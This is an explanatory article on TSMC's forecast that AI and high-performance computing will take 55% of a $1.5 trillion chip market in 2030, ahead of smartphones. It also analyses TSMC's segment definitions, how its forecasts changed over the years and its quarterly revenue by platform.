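# TSMC's 2030 forecast: AI and high-performance computing ahead of smartphones in chip demand

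## TSMC's 2030 forecast and how it sorts chips

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest contract chipmaker, which means it makes chips that other companies design and sell. In spring 2026 it forecast that worldwide chip sales would exceed $1.5 trillion in 2030, with artificial intelligence (AI) and high-performance computing (HPC) together accounting for 55%. Smartphones would account for 20%, cars for 10%, and the Internet of Things (IoT), which covers connected devices such as smartwatches and factory sensors, for 10%. Kevin Zhang, the deputy co-chief operating officer who presented the figures, said that AI was replacing smartphones as the industry's main source of growth.

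The 55% is a share of all chipmakers' sales, not of TSMC's, and the category it covers includes a lot of hardware that has little to do with AI.

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The customer, often a "fabless" firm with no factory, designs the chip and sells it under its own name. The foundry charges for printing the design on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many copies of the chip. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC states that it has never designed or marketed a chip of its own, a commitment dating from its founding in 1987 and meant to assure customers that it will not compete with them. It made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. Few companies see so many orders so early, which is a reason to take its forecast seriously. But TSMC also has a stake in the forecast, since high-performance computing is the largest part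 of its business and it is building factories to match the demand it predicts.

### The figures and their dates

TSMC gave a total and a set of percentages. Multiplying them out gives the dollar values.

| Segment | Share of 2030 market | Sales if the market is $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| AI and HPC | 55% | $825 billion |
| Smartphones | 20% | $300 billion |
| Automotive | 10% | $150 billion |
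| Internet of Things | 10% | $150 billion |
| Everything else | 5% | $75 billion |

The figures are rounded, and the AI and HPC share is probably a minimum, since *TSMC Technology Symposium 2026 Overview* (Nenni, 2026) gives it as "over 55%" of a market that would exceed $1.5 trillion. The last row is what remains after the four named segments. *Unleashing the intelligence revolution*, a 2026 article in the trade magazine Silicon Semiconductor, describes it only as other emerging and legacy applications. It probably includes televisions, set-top boxes and cameras, because TSMC keeps a separate category for them in its own accounts.

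Zhang showed the split first in Silicon Valley. TSMC holds a yearly series of technology symposiums for its customers, and TSMC (2026) opened that year's series in Santa Clara, California, on 22 April. Nenni published the percentages the same day, from a press briefing that Zhang gave before the event. Most of the press coverage dates from the Taiwan symposium in Hsinchu on 14 May. Reporting for Reuters that day from TSMC's presentation materials, Lee (2026), in *TSMC says global chip market to hit $1.5 trillion by 2030*, noted that the previous forecast had been $1 trillion. (In that earlier version, as Taiwan News (2025) reported it, AI had 45%.)

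TSMC then showed the same slide at events in other regions. The Europe symposium followed on 28 May, according to the events calendar of the chip-design software company Silvaco. TSMC repeated the split to customers behind closed doors in Shanghai on 25 June, according to *AI丨台積電料全球半導體市場今年突破1萬億美元* (2026) in the Hong Kong business daily 信報財經新聞. Zhang repeated the $1.5 trillion and 55% figures in Yokohama on 3 July, according to TechNews' *台積電：2030 年半導體市場將突破 1.5 兆美元* (2026), which cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei.

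By then the total was already looking low. On 2 June, World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), which compiles the industry's sales figures, had forecast that the market would reach $1.51 trillion in 2026, four years ahead of TSMC's date (*Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026*, WSTS, 2026). Libnanews' *Semi-conducteurs : WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de ventes en 2027* (2026) reports that on 1 December WSTS raised its 2026 figure to $1.803 trillion and forecast $2.599 trillion for 2027. TSMC said the market would "exceed" $1.5 trillion, so these figures don't directly contradict its forecast, but the dollar column above is best read as a scale for the percentages. If 2030 sales only equalled WSTS's figure for 2027, a 55% share would be worth about $1.43 trillion, nearly the whole market that TSMC described.

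A comparison that circulated in May is also out of date. Capacity's *TSMC's $1.5tn chip forecast signals decade of pressure* (2026) credits Zhang with pointing out that $825 billion would be more than the entire chip market at the time. That is true of the 2025 market, which WSTS put at $796 billion, but the 2026 market is far larger than $825 billion.

### What Zhang said about phones and AI

In his best-known statement, made at Hsinchu, Zhang said that smartphones and other mobile devices had been the main driver of the semiconductor industry's growth over the past decade, and that "AI will be the one to carry us into the next decade", in Taipei Times's (2026) wording. His data split AI's part of the growth into training (building a model) and inference (running it for users). Each would supply half in 2026, and by 2030 inference would be far ahead.

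According to Focus Taiwan's *AI to drive semiconductor growth to US$1.5 trillion by 2030* (2026), he also said that smartphones would continue to drive semiconductor innovation, and gave the example of handsets with 2-nanometre chips going on sale later that year. "2-nanometre" refers to a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology, and the newest node is the most expensive to use. His remark is therefore about which products adopt new technology early, and smartphones can do so even while their share of chip sales shrinks.

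Zhang later called AI computing power the most critical commodity and said TSMC's AI chips were in short supply, speaking at a Nikkei forum on 11 November, according to DIGITIMES's *張曉強：AI算力成最關鍵商品 台積電AI晶片供不應求* (2026).

### What a chip sells for and what the foundry earns

In this forecast, the semiconductor market means a year's worldwide sales of finished chips, at the price the chip seller receives. TSMC's revenue is what its customers pay it for manufacturing. If a fabless company sells a chip for $1,000 and pays the foundry $300 to make it, the market total rises by $1,000 and foundry revenue rises by $300. Adding the two would count the $300 twice, because the $1,000 price already includes it.

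The actual proportions in 2025 were similar. TSMC estimates in its annual report that the foundry sector took in $305 billion and that its own share was 40%, or about $122 billion. Zhang said at Hsinchu that TSMC had helped its customers sell more than $350 billion of chips that year. By those figures, TSMC received at most about 35 cents for each dollar of its customers' chip sales.

Zhang also forecast that the foundry sector would reach $500 billion by 2030. TSMC now uses a broader definition of the sector, "Foundry 2.0", which includes packaging, testing, the making of masks (the stencils for printing chips), and companies other than memory makers that manufacture their own designs. The forecast therefore doesn't mean that one third of all chips will come from contract manufacturers. If the $500 billion uses the new definition, as TSMC says all its references to the sector now do, it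 implies growth of a little over 10% a year from 2025.

The two measures can also grow at different rates. Nenni argued in April that 2026 might be the first year the industry outgrew TSMC. He expected TSMC's revenue to rise 30–40% and the market around 45%. Wafer prices were stable, he wrote, and most of the market's growth came from higher chip prices, mainly for memory but also for some AI chips. When a designer raises the price of a chip, the market and that segment's share of it grow even if the designer orders no more wafers. WSTS's December forecast of 127% market growth for 2026 implies a far wider gap than Nenni expected.

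TSMC (2026) reported that HPC made up 66% of its own revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and smartphones 22%. The forecast's 55% and 20% are instead shares of the projected 2030 sales of all chipmakers together.

### What each segment contains

TSMC sorts its business into end-use segments that it calls platforms, according to the kind of product a chip goes into. The names in the forecast match the platform names in the annual report, and the natural assumption is that the contents match too. That assumption is an inference, though a safe one for the main categories. The report names these contents:

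| Platform | Products | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| HPC | PCs, tablets, game consoles, servers, base stations | AI accelerators, PC and server processors, consumer graphics chips, programmable chips, high-speed networking chips |
| Smartphones | Phones, from mainstream to premium | Main processors, radio chips, power management, sensors, display chips |
| Automotive | Cars, both electric and combustion | Processors for driver assistance and infotainment, microcontrollers, in-car networking, sensors, power management |
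| Internet of Things | Smartwatches, AI glasses, smart appliances, energy monitors, factory automation | Low-power processors, radio chips, sensors, power management |
| Digital consumer electronics | Televisions, set-top boxes, cameras | Video, wireless and power-management chips |

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train or run AI models, such as a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) or a cloud company's own design. TSMC groups accelerators with very different hardware in its HPC platform. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results*, an article on the third quarter of 2025, calls the platform broad and "somewhat ambiguous" because it ranges from entry-level PC processors and console chips to the largest accelerators.

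TSMC counts games consoles as HPC but televisions as consumer electronics. Its HPC category also includes tablets, but not phones, and it includes base stations even though they carry phone traffic. Other forecasters define their categories differently, so their percentages can't be compared with TSMC's without adjustment.

The forecast's "AI and HPC" category is not the same as "AI", because its $825 billion includes some chips for ordinary laptops and consoles and leaves out the AI handled by chips in phones, cars and glasses.

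### Four chips, sorted

TSMC counts laptop processors as HPC, whether or not the laptop ever runs an AI model. Its annual report lists PCs among the HPC platform's products and PC processors among its chips. Chips made with the same process can fall into different categories depending on the end product. Tom's Hardware describes two Apple chip families that TSMC makes with the same 3-nanometre process: the A19 for phones and the M5 for desktops, notebooks and high-end tablets. By TSMC's list of products, the A19 is a smartphone chip and the M5 is an HPC chip.

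TSMC also classes *AI accelerators* as HPC, but their memory complicates the classification. An accelerator needs data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so it has stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it in the same package. TSMC assembles these packages with a method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). The operations chapter of its annual report describes CoWoS as a way to join processors and HBM stacks for HPC products, which clearly places the combined package in the HPC segment. TSMC's forecasters very likely count the full value of the HBM there too, for reasons given below, but this is an inference.

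*A phone chip that runs AI on the device* is a smartphone chip. TSMC discusses this kind of AI, which it calls "edge AI", under its smartphone platform, as one of the things that will keep demand for advanced phone chips growing. Ray Wan, TSMC's director of business for the Asia-Pacific region, said at Hsinchu that phones were gradually becoming personal AI assistants. However far that goes, the chips inside them stay in the 20%. If the phone instead sends the request to a data centre, the chips that process it are server chips, and their sales are almost certainly in the 55%, judging by TSMC's product lists. The same AI feature can therefore add to either segment, depending on where the computing happens.

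*A car's driving computer* counts as automotive. The annual report explicitly puts chips for advanced driver assistance under that platform and lists manufacturing processes down to 3 nanometres for them. TSMC classes them as automotive rather than HPC even though the technology is close to what goes into data centres. At the April symposium, TSMC announced a version of its 2-nanometre process for cars, due to finish its qualification tests in 2028. Zhang said in May that full self-driving would need thousands of trillions of operations per second, compared with hundreds of trillions in today's cars. The servers on which a carmaker trains its driving software presumably count as HPC, so a self-driving car generates sales in both segments.

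### Where memory fits

TSMC's category descriptions don't specify whether the $1.5 trillion forecast includes memory or, if so, which segment memory belongs to. It is the largest item whose place in the forecast is unclear.

The first has a fairly firm answer, though it takes some arithmetic. TSMC's habit is to measure a market without memory. In the annual report it puts that narrower market at $611 billion in 2025 and projects growth of about 10% a year through 2030, which comes to

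611 × 1.10⁵ ≈ $984 billion.

The symposium figure is about $516 billion higher. Zhang said on 14 May that AI demand and rising memory prices would push the market far above $1 trillion in 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *張曉強：AI推升半導體今年遠超1兆美元 COUPE將成CoWoS後新關鍵字*, a report on a Taiwanese news site. (The same report gives the AI and HPC share as about 50%, which looks like rounding, since its other shares are the usual ones.) The research firm Gartner (2026) forecast in August that chips other than memory would bring in only $718 billion in 2026. A total far above $1 trillion for that year therefore has to include memory, and there is no sign that TSMC changed its definition between 2026 and 2030 on the same slide. Zhang also tied the 2030 figure to memory prices, according to the news agency 中評社's *台積電：AI助攻2030半導體產值1.5兆* (2026).

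The $516 billion may not be a reliable estimate of memory sales. Zhang also said at Hsinchu that the chips TSMC makes for its customers would be worth more than $1 trillion in four years. That is more than the $984 billion that the annual report's growth rate implies for all manufacturers' non-memory chips. Either TSMC had become more optimistic since it wrote the report, or the $1 trillion includes the HBM in finished accelerators, or both.

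Most memory sales must be spread across the four named segments, because the unnamed 5% is worth only $75 billion, while Gartner puts memory sales at $220 billion in 2025 and $837 billion in 2026. Memory is presumably sorted by device, like other chips, such as HBM and server memory under AI and HPC, and phone memory under smartphones. This reading fits the numbers, but TSMC does not spell it out in its platform descriptions.

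HBM can be counted twice in a forecast. A memory maker sells the stacks, and the accelerator's seller then charges for a package that contains them, so a forecaster who adds up both sales would need to subtract the memory once. How TSMC's forecast handles this makes some difference to its AI and high-performance computing total, because accelerators account for much of that segment.

The treatment of memory also affects how to interpret a change in the segments' shares. When memory prices rise, the segments that use the most memory gain share, even if nobody buys an extra server or phone.

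### Segment share and contribution to growth

Coverage of TSMC's forecast often confuses the largest segment with the main source of growth. These are separate claims that need separate evidence.

A segment's share is its sales divided by total sales in the same year. For AI and HPC in TSMC's forecast:

> Segment sales in 2030: $825 billion. All chip sales in 2030: $1,500 billion.
> Share: 825 ÷ 1,500 = 55%.

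Its contribution to growth is the change in its sales divided by the change in total sales over the same period. WSTS's figures for memory from 2025 to 2026 give a real case (memory is a type of chip and not an end use, but the calculation is the same):

Memory sales rise from $230 billion to $1,023 billion, and total sales rise from $796 billion to $1,803 billion. Memory accounts for $793 billion of the $1,008 billion increase, or about 79%, although it makes up only 57% of 2026 sales.

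The largest segment of a market can contribute nothing to its growth. If sales of PC chips were $500 billion in both years while the whole market grew from $900 billion to $1,000 billion, PC chips would be the largest segment, with half of all sales, but would have added nothing to growth. Zhang's statement about the past decade concerns growth. Smartphones may have been the main driver of growth in those years without ever outselling computing chips.

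According to Taipei Times, Zhang said the 55% went against the conventional idea that edge devices, such as phones, consume the most silicon. That idea may be wrong, but the 55% is a share of revenue, which is weak evidence of how much silicon a segment uses. An accelerator that sells at a premium brings in more money for the same area of silicon, so a segment could have 55% of sales and much less than 55% of the wafers.

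How far, then, does the 55% support the claim that AI will be the main source of growth? On its own it can't, because it describes a single year and growth needs two. But the link between the measures is simple enough to show what else is needed. Write *s₀* and *s₁* for a segment's share at the start and the end, and *M₀* and *M₁* for the size of the market. Then

contribution = *s₁* + (*s₁* − *s₀*) × *M₀* ÷ (*M₁* − *M₀*).

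In a growing market, a segment whose share rises supplies a larger share of the growth than its final share of the market. So if AI and HPC had less than 55% of the market in 2025 and reach 55% in 2030, they will have supplied more than 55% of the growth between those years. If the market grows from $796 billion in 2025 (WSTS's figure) to $1.5 trillion in 2030 (TSMC's), they will have supplied more than half of the growth as long as they held less than about 59% of the market in 2025. If smartphones' share falls to 20%, they will have supplied less than a fifth of the growth, because a segment whose share falls contributes less than its final share.

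Given Zhang's forecast, this makes his claim arithmetically modest. The reference to "AI" is less well supported, because the calculation covers a segment that includes PCs, tablets and consoles, and it cannot separate their contribution from that of accelerators. TSMC's expectations for 2026 do suggest that the growth is in servers. In its annual report, the company projects that PC shipments will decline and server shipments will grow by a low-teens percentage, and it attributes the server growth to the "AI arms race".

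## How TSMC's forecast of the 2030 mix changed between 2023 and 2026

TSMC has forecast the size of the 2030 chip market every year since at least 2022, and since 2023 it has split the forecast by end use. Every forecast is for 2030, so a difference between two of them means TSMC changed its expectations. The smartphone column below gives four estimates of the same 2030 figure and does not show how sales change from year to year.

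| Forecast made in | 2030 market | HPC, including AI | Smartphones | Automotive | Internet of Things | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $1 trillion | 40% ($400bn) | 30% ($300bn) | 15% ($150bn) | 10% ($100bn) | 5% ($50bn) |
| 2024 | $1 trillion | 40% ($400bn) | 30% ($300bn) | 15% ($150bn) | 10% ($100bn) | 5% ($50bn) |
| 2025 | over $1 trillion | 45% ($450bn) | 25% ($250bn) | 15% ($150bn) | 10% ($100bn) | 5% ($50bn) |
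| 2026 | over $1.5 trillion | 55% ($825bn) | 20% ($300bn) | 10% ($150bn) | 10% ($150bn) | 5% ($75bn) |

The dollar amounts are based on totals of exactly $1 trillion or $1.5 trillion. For 2025 and 2026, the last column is the remainder after subtracting the four named segments from the total.

### The trillion-dollar forecasts, 2022 to 2025

TSMC's 2022 forecast gave total chip revenue for 2030 without dividing it by market. Liu (2022), in *TSMC chairman Mark Liu describes how the world's largest chipmaker is reimagining the semiconductor industry*, cited McKinsey for the estimate that yearly revenue would exceed $1 trillion by 2030. TSMC's summary of its 2022 symposium (TSMC, 2022) doesn't give a breakdown by market either. In early 2023, the head of TSMC's North American business still listed the growing segments without their shares in the abstract of a talk (Keller, 2023, *Semiconductor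 Industry*).

The percentages seem to date from April 2023. SemiWiki (2023), reporting from that month's North American symposium, gave 40% for HPC, 30% for smartphones, 15% for automotive and 10% for the Internet of Things, in a market that would "approach" $1 trillion. Later that year, the head of TSMC Europe showed slides with the same split, credited to a "TSMC Estimate", and the remaining 5% labeled "others" (de Bot (2023), in *Advanced CMOS drives sustainable semiconductor market growth*).

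SemiWiki also explained that TSMC bases its forecasts on its customers' forecasts, so both can be wrong at the same time. This had just happened with the forecasts for 2023. At the same symposium, chief executive C.C. Wei joked that he would not give a forecast for the year, because he had predicted double-digit growth for TSMC in 2023 and the company now expected a decline.

TSMC's forecast of the 2030 mix did not change in 2024. Co-chief operating officer Y.J. Mii presented the full split in Antwerp in May, and Taiwan News reported the same five percentages and $1 trillion total as before. Zafar's *TSMC VP Believes AI Can Push Semiconductor Revenue To $1 Trillion* reports that Min Cao, a vice president, again put HPC at 40% later that year.

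By then, TSMC had reason to think the figure was low. In *Semiconductor Industry*, a talk to chip engineers that February, Zhang (2024) called the trillion dollars a "common consensus" but said it left out the trillions that Sam Altman of OpenAI planned to invest in chips and the $400 billion AI market that Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, projected by 2028. TSMC had forecast $400 billion for the whole HPC segment in 2030, and AI was only part of that. If Su was roughly right, and was counting the same kind of sales, TSMC's figure was too small. Zhang didn't take a side, and said that nobody knew exactly how AI would shape the growth curve.

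TSMC corrected its 2030 forecast in two steps, a year apart. In spring 2025 it moved five percentage points from smartphones to HPC and left the other segments and the total unchanged. Because the total was unchanged, the shift cut the smartphone forecast by $50 billion, the only such cut in the series. In spring 2026 TSMC raised the total by half.

The forecasts can be compared across these years only if they use the same categories and cover the same market, which they seem to do, more or less. Generative AI is already the first HPC example on de Bot's slides, followed by network switching, optical links, blockchain and base stations, so the 40% included AI even though TSMC added it to the segment's name later. De Bot's "mobile" category also includes virtual- and augmented-reality devices, whereas TSMC now lists AI glasses under the Internet of Things, so a small share of demand may have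 moved between those two categories.

The older forecasts appear to include memory chips, as the 2026 one does, so memory probably does not distort the comparison. At its 2025 symposium, TSMC put the 2024 market at $656 billion, according to 3D InCites' *TSMC 2025 Technology Symposium* (2025). That is more than the $611 billion TSMC's annual report gives for all non-memory chips a year later, in 2025.

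### Where the added $500 billion goes

AI and HPC account for $375 billion, or 75%, of the $500 billion that TSMC added between its 2025 and 2026 forecasts. Smartphones and the Internet of Things account for $50 billion each and the remaining uses for $25 billion, while the forecast for cars did not change. TSMC raised its forecast for AI and HPC by 83% and its forecast for all other chips combined by 23%.

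So the smartphone share fell from 25% to 20% while the forecast for smartphone chip sales went *up*, from $250 billion to $300 billion. The general rule is easy to work out. The 2026 total is one and a half times the 2025 total, so a segment keeps its dollars as long as it keeps two thirds of its old share:

Between 2023 and 2026, TSMC lowered smartphones' share of its 2030 forecast from 25% to 20% and automotive's share from 15% to 10%. The total forecast in 2023 was two-thirds of the 2026 total, so the earlier shares equal about 16.7% and 10% of the new total. The forecast for smartphone demand therefore rose, while the forecast for automotive demand did not change.

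TSMC's 2030 forecast for smartphone chips is now back at its 2023 figure of $300 billion. The forecast for automotive chips has stayed at $150 billion throughout, but their share fell by a third in 2026 because the expected total market had grown by half. The unchanged figure is therefore a kind of downgrade, and the reasons for it lie in the car market. The Internet of Things kept its 10% share, so its dollar figure rose by half to $150 billion, the same as automotive.

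None of this settles whether smartphone chip sales will grow between now and 2030, since the forecasts give no figure for today's sales.

The table also shows that TSMC already had HPC ahead of smartphones in its 2023 forecast, by $100 billion. The gap grew to $200 billion in the 2025 forecast and $525 billion in the 2026 forecast. Zhang had already made his point about edge devices and silicon in February 2024, when discussing the 40% figure, which he compared with mobile and the Internet of Things combined. Liu wrote in June 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, that HPC had "already surpassed the smartphone as a growth driver". He gave no TSMC figures for this. The market research he cited valued the HPC chipset market at $13.68 billion in 2027, which must rest on a far narrower definition than the one behind TSMC's $400 billion.

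### How much of the increase had already happened

One might read the jump from $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion as a bet on faster growth in the late 2020s. The arithmetic points elsewhere. In May 2025 Zhang expected the market to grow by a little over 10% that year, according to Focus Taiwan's *Semiconductor industry to grow by over 10% in 2025* (2025). By April 2026, in Nenni's account, the outcome for 2025 was 23% and the projection for 2026 was about 45%. Starting from the $656 billion of 2024, the two forecasts then imply these paths:

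The 2025 forecast of $1,000 billion in 2030 implies growth of about 6.7% a year from about $722 billion in 2025 ($656 billion × 1.10). The 2026 forecast of $1,500 billion in 2030 implies growth of about 6.4% a year from about $1,170 billion in 2026 ($656 billion × 1.23 × 1.45).

The growth rate for the later years is almost the same in both forecasts, and if anything slightly lower in the newer one. On the older forecast's path, the market would have reached about $770 billion in 2026. The newer path is $400 billion higher in 2026 and $500 billion higher in 2030. So roughly four fifths of the 2030 revision comes from growth that had already happened or was expected within the year, and that TSMC assumed the market would keep.

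This calculation is less precise than its decimals suggest, because TSMC gave both totals as minimums and may have expected faster growth. Still, it changes what the 2026 forecast depends on. If Nenni is right that higher prices account for most of the 45%, then for the forecast to hold, either prices must stay high or volumes must rise enough to make up for a fall.

TSMC's figures for the chips it makes itself are harder to reconcile with this. In 2025 it expected them to account for $500 billion of the 2030 market at its customers' selling prices, up from $250 billion in 2024, according to 3D InCites. A year later Zhang put the 2030 figure at more than $1 trillion. That increase of at least $500 billion is as large as the increase in the whole market, which would leave chips from all other factories at about $500 billion in both forecasts. Memory makers run their own factories, so higher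 memory prices should have raised that number. Zhang's figure may include HBM, which would reduce the mismatch, or the figures may be too heavily rounded to give a reliable difference.

### What rounding could hide

The shares are probably rounded, since every one in the series is a multiple of five. Silicon Semiconductor also qualified the 2026 shares with "roughly", "around" and "approximately". If TSMC rounded each share to the nearest 5%, a reported 55% could be anything from 52.5% to 57.5%. An error of 2.5 percentage points equals $37.5 billion in a $1.5 trillion market and $25 billion in a $1 trillion market. These errors can add up when one forecast is subtracted from the other, so each change in dollar value could be off by as much as $62.5 billion.

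| Segment | Change from the 2025 to the 2026 forecast | Range with rounding |
|---|---|---|
| AI and HPC | +$375bn | +$312.5bn to +$437.5bn |
| Smartphones | +$50bn | −$12.5bn to +$112.5bn |
| Automotive | none | −$62.5bn to +$62.5bn |
| Internet of Things | +$50bn | −$12.5bn to +$112.5bn |

AI and HPC therefore account for most of the added $500 billion, between 62.5% and 87.5% of it. If the "over 45%" that 3D InCites reported in 2025 and the "over 55%" of 2026 are taken literally as minimums, the range narrows to between 70% and 82.5%.

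The changes for the smaller segments are less certain. The smartphone forecast likely rose, but this is not certain. The forecast for cars looks flat, but it could have been cut or increased by more than a third, so the exact $150 billion is not a sound basis for conclusions. HPC still ranks ahead of smartphones in the 2023 forecast, because its lowest possible share (37.5%) is above the highest possible share for smartphones (32.5%). The forecast smartphone share also fell by at least five points between 2023 and 2026.

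The dollar amounts depend more on the market's total size than on rounding. *Global chip market to exceed US$2 trillion by 2030* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that an executive of the industry association SEMI expects the 2030 market to exceed $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, the same shares would give AI and HPC $1.1 trillion and smartphones $400 billion.

### One segment under several names

News reports use at least four names for the largest segment in the forecast. In 2025, Focus Taiwan and Taiwan News (2025) both attributed the 45% to "AI applications", while 3D InCites, covering that year's symposium in Santa Clara, attributed it to AI and HPC together. After Zhang's talk in Yokohama in July 2026, TechNews called the 55% segment HPC. DIGITIMES's headline on the same talk, *台積電張曉強：2030年半導體市場突破1.5兆美元 AI與伺服器佔比過半* (2026), called it "AI and servers", which leaves out the segment's PCs and consoles.

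The broad label is almost certainly right, since the 45% continues a series that TSMC had been calling HPC. The narrow label can mislead readers who compare "HPC, 40%" from 2024 with "AI, 45%" from 2025. They may think a new category has overtaken an old one, when TSMC had raised its forecast for a single segment by five percentage points.

A more serious mistake is to read the forecast shares as shares of TSMC's own revenue. In the comments on an AnandTech article, a reader quotes a sentence that presents 40%, 30% and 15% as the expected make-up of TSMC's revenue in 2030. 3D InCites nearly makes the same mistake when it notes that the 45% is lower than the 59% of its own revenue that TSMC had just reported for HPC. HPC already supplied 44% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2023, according to Zafar, so a forecast of 40% of TSMC's revenue for 2030 would have meant that the company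 expected HPC's share to fall.

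## TSMC's own sales: from smartphones to high-performance computing

HPC has been TSMC's largest source of revenue in every full year since 2022. In 2020, smartphones brought in almost half of the company's revenue and HPC a third. By the third quarter of 2026, HPC brought in more than three times as much as smartphones.

The yearly figures below come from TSMC's audited accounts, which report revenue by platform in New Taiwan dollars (NT$). *2021Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements* gives the figures for 2020 and 2021, *2023Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements* those for 2022 and 2023, and *2025Q4 Consolidated Financial Statements* those for 2024 and 2025.

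| Year | Total (NT$ billion) | HPC | Smartphones | Internet of Things | Automotive | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,339 | 440 (33%) | 645 (48%) | 110 (8%) | 44 (3%) | 99 (7%) |
| 2021 | 1,587 | 588 (37%) | 695 (44%) | 133 (8%) | 67 (4%) | 104 (7%) |
| 2022 | 2,264 | 932 (41%) | 889 (39%) | 196 (9%) | 116 (5%) | 130 (6%) |
| 2023 | 2,162 | 935 (43%) | 815 (38%) | 162 (7%) | 134 (6%) | 116 (5%) |
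| 2024 | 2,894 | 1,477 (51%) | 1,005 (35%) | 166 (6%) | 139 (5%) | 107 (4%) |
| 2025 | 3,809 | 2,193 (58%) | 1,111 (29%) | 191 (5%) | 187 (5%) | 128 (3%) |

"Other" combines digital consumer electronics with TSMC's own "others" line. Because of rounding, some rows don't add up exactly.

TSMC's smartphone revenue rose 72% between 2020 and 2025, while its HPC revenue grew fivefold. HPC supplied 71% of the NT$2,470 billion increase in TSMC's yearly revenue, and smartphones supplied 19%. Automotive revenue more than quadrupled but supplied only 6% of the increase because it started from a small base.

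In 2021, smartphones were still TSMC's larger platform, but HPC sales grew by NT$148 billion, compared with NT$50 billion for smartphones. At least for TSMC, this supports Mark Liu's remark in June 2022 that HPC had already passed the smartphone as a growth driver.

In 2023, HPC's share of revenue rose by two points even though its sales barely moved in New Taiwan dollars and fell by about 4% in US dollars. The share rose because smartphone revenue dropped 8%. Growth returned in 2024, when HPC accounted for 74% of the increase in revenue and smartphones for nearly all the rest. In 2025, HPC accounted for 78% of the increase and smartphones for 12%.

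### When HPC passed smartphones

TSMC's HPC sales first exceeded its smartphone sales in the first quarter of 2022, when the company reported 41% of revenue from HPC and 40% from smartphones. In the previous quarter, the shares had been 37% and 44%. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC’s Quarterly High-performance Computing Sales Surpass Smartphones for First Time* (2022) reports that HPC sales grew 26% between the two quarters. 2022 was also the first full year in which HPC sales were higher.

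HPC overtook smartphones in a season when phone chip sales are usually weak. Phone makers launch many of their most expensive models in the autumn, so TSMC ships most of the chips for them in the second half of the year, and smartphone revenue tends to drop afterwards. In January 2022, TSMC told investors to expect a milder seasonal drop than in recent years (TSMC, 2022). Its published revenue shares imply that smartphone revenue stayed roughly level from one quarter to the next, so HPC moved ahead because its own revenue grew.

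The lead didn't last. In the fourth quarter of 2022, according to the transcript in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2022 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, HPC revenue rose 10% to reach 42% of the total, and smartphone revenue fell 4%, which left it at 38%. Undoing those changes gives the third quarter, in units of 1% of fourth-quarter revenue:

> HPC: 42 ÷ 1.10 = 38.2. Smartphones: 38 ÷ 0.96 = 39.6.

So smartphones must have been slightly ahead again that summer. The two platforms were level again in the last quarter of 2023, when smartphone revenue rose 27% from the previous quarter and each platform made up 43% of TSMC's revenue. A year later, the gap was too wide for a phone launch to close, with HPC at 53% and smartphones at 35%.

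AI accelerators probably played a modest part in HPC overtaking smartphones in 2022. Counterpoint Research thought that Apple was TSMC's biggest HPC customer in 2021 because of the M-series processors in its PCs and tablets. Other large customers included AMD, Nvidia, Broadcom, Marvell and Intel. Laptop processors count as HPC, so Apple's switch to its own Mac processors raised the HPC figures, just as demand from AI data centres would. The rise in HPC's share of sales from 43% in 2023 to 51% in 2024 is a better sign of when AI spending reached TSMC.

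### The quarters of 2025 and 2026

| Quarter | Revenue | HPC | Smartphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter 2025 | about $30.1 billion | about 60% | about 27% |
| Third quarter 2025 | $33.10 billion | 57% | 30% |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | $33.73 billion | 55% | 32% |
| First quarter 2026 | about $35.9 billion | about 61–62% | 26% |
| Second quarter 2026 | $40.2 billion | 66% | 22% |
| Third quarter 2026 | $46.72 billion | 68% | 21% |

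The approximate figures follow from the growth rates TSMC gave for the next quarter. The first-quarter 2026 smartphone share is from AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026), and the third-quarter 2026 figures are from Market Business News.

Seasonal phone launches temporarily raised smartphones' share of TSMC's revenue from about 27% to 32% over the last three quarters of 2025, while HPC's share fell by about five points. Refinitiv's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) records a 19% rise in smartphone revenue in the third quarter, while HPC revenue stayed flat. TweakTown's *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter, its best quarter in history* notes that Apple's new A19 phone chips contributed to sales that quarter. Smartphone revenue rose another 11% in the fourth quarter, then fell by 11% and 4% in the next two quarters.

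Comparing the same quarter in different years removes most of this effect. The smartphone share fell from 35% in the fourth quarter of 2024 to 32% in the fourth quarter of 2025.

In 2026 the usual seasonal rise in smartphone revenue no longer increased its share of TSMC's revenue. Smartphone revenue rose 10% in the third quarter, ahead of the autumn phone launches, but HPC revenue rose 22%, and the smartphone share slipped from 22% to 21%.

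TSMC took in about $122.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, slightly more than the $122.42 billion it reported for all of 2025. About 65% of the 2026 revenue came from high-performance computing and 23% from smartphones.

### One year's growth, worked through

The third quarters of 2025 and 2026 can be compared fairly because they fall at the same point in the yearly cycle of phone sales. TSMC (2025) reported revenue of $33.10 billion for the third quarter of 2025. Multiplying a quarter's revenue by a platform's share gives that platform's revenue, so HPC revenue in that quarter was 57% × $33.10 billion = $18.87 billion.

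| | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Change | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPC | $18.87bn | $31.77bn | +$12.90bn | 95% |
| Smartphones | $9.93bn | $9.81bn | −$0.12bn | −1% |
| Everything else | $4.30bn | $5.14bn | +$0.84bn | 6% |
| Total | $33.10bn | $46.72bn | +$13.62bn | 100% |

Smartphones' share of TSMC's revenue fell from 30% to 21%, while smartphone revenue stayed at roughly $9.9 billion. High-performance computing accounted for nearly all of the growth in total revenue.

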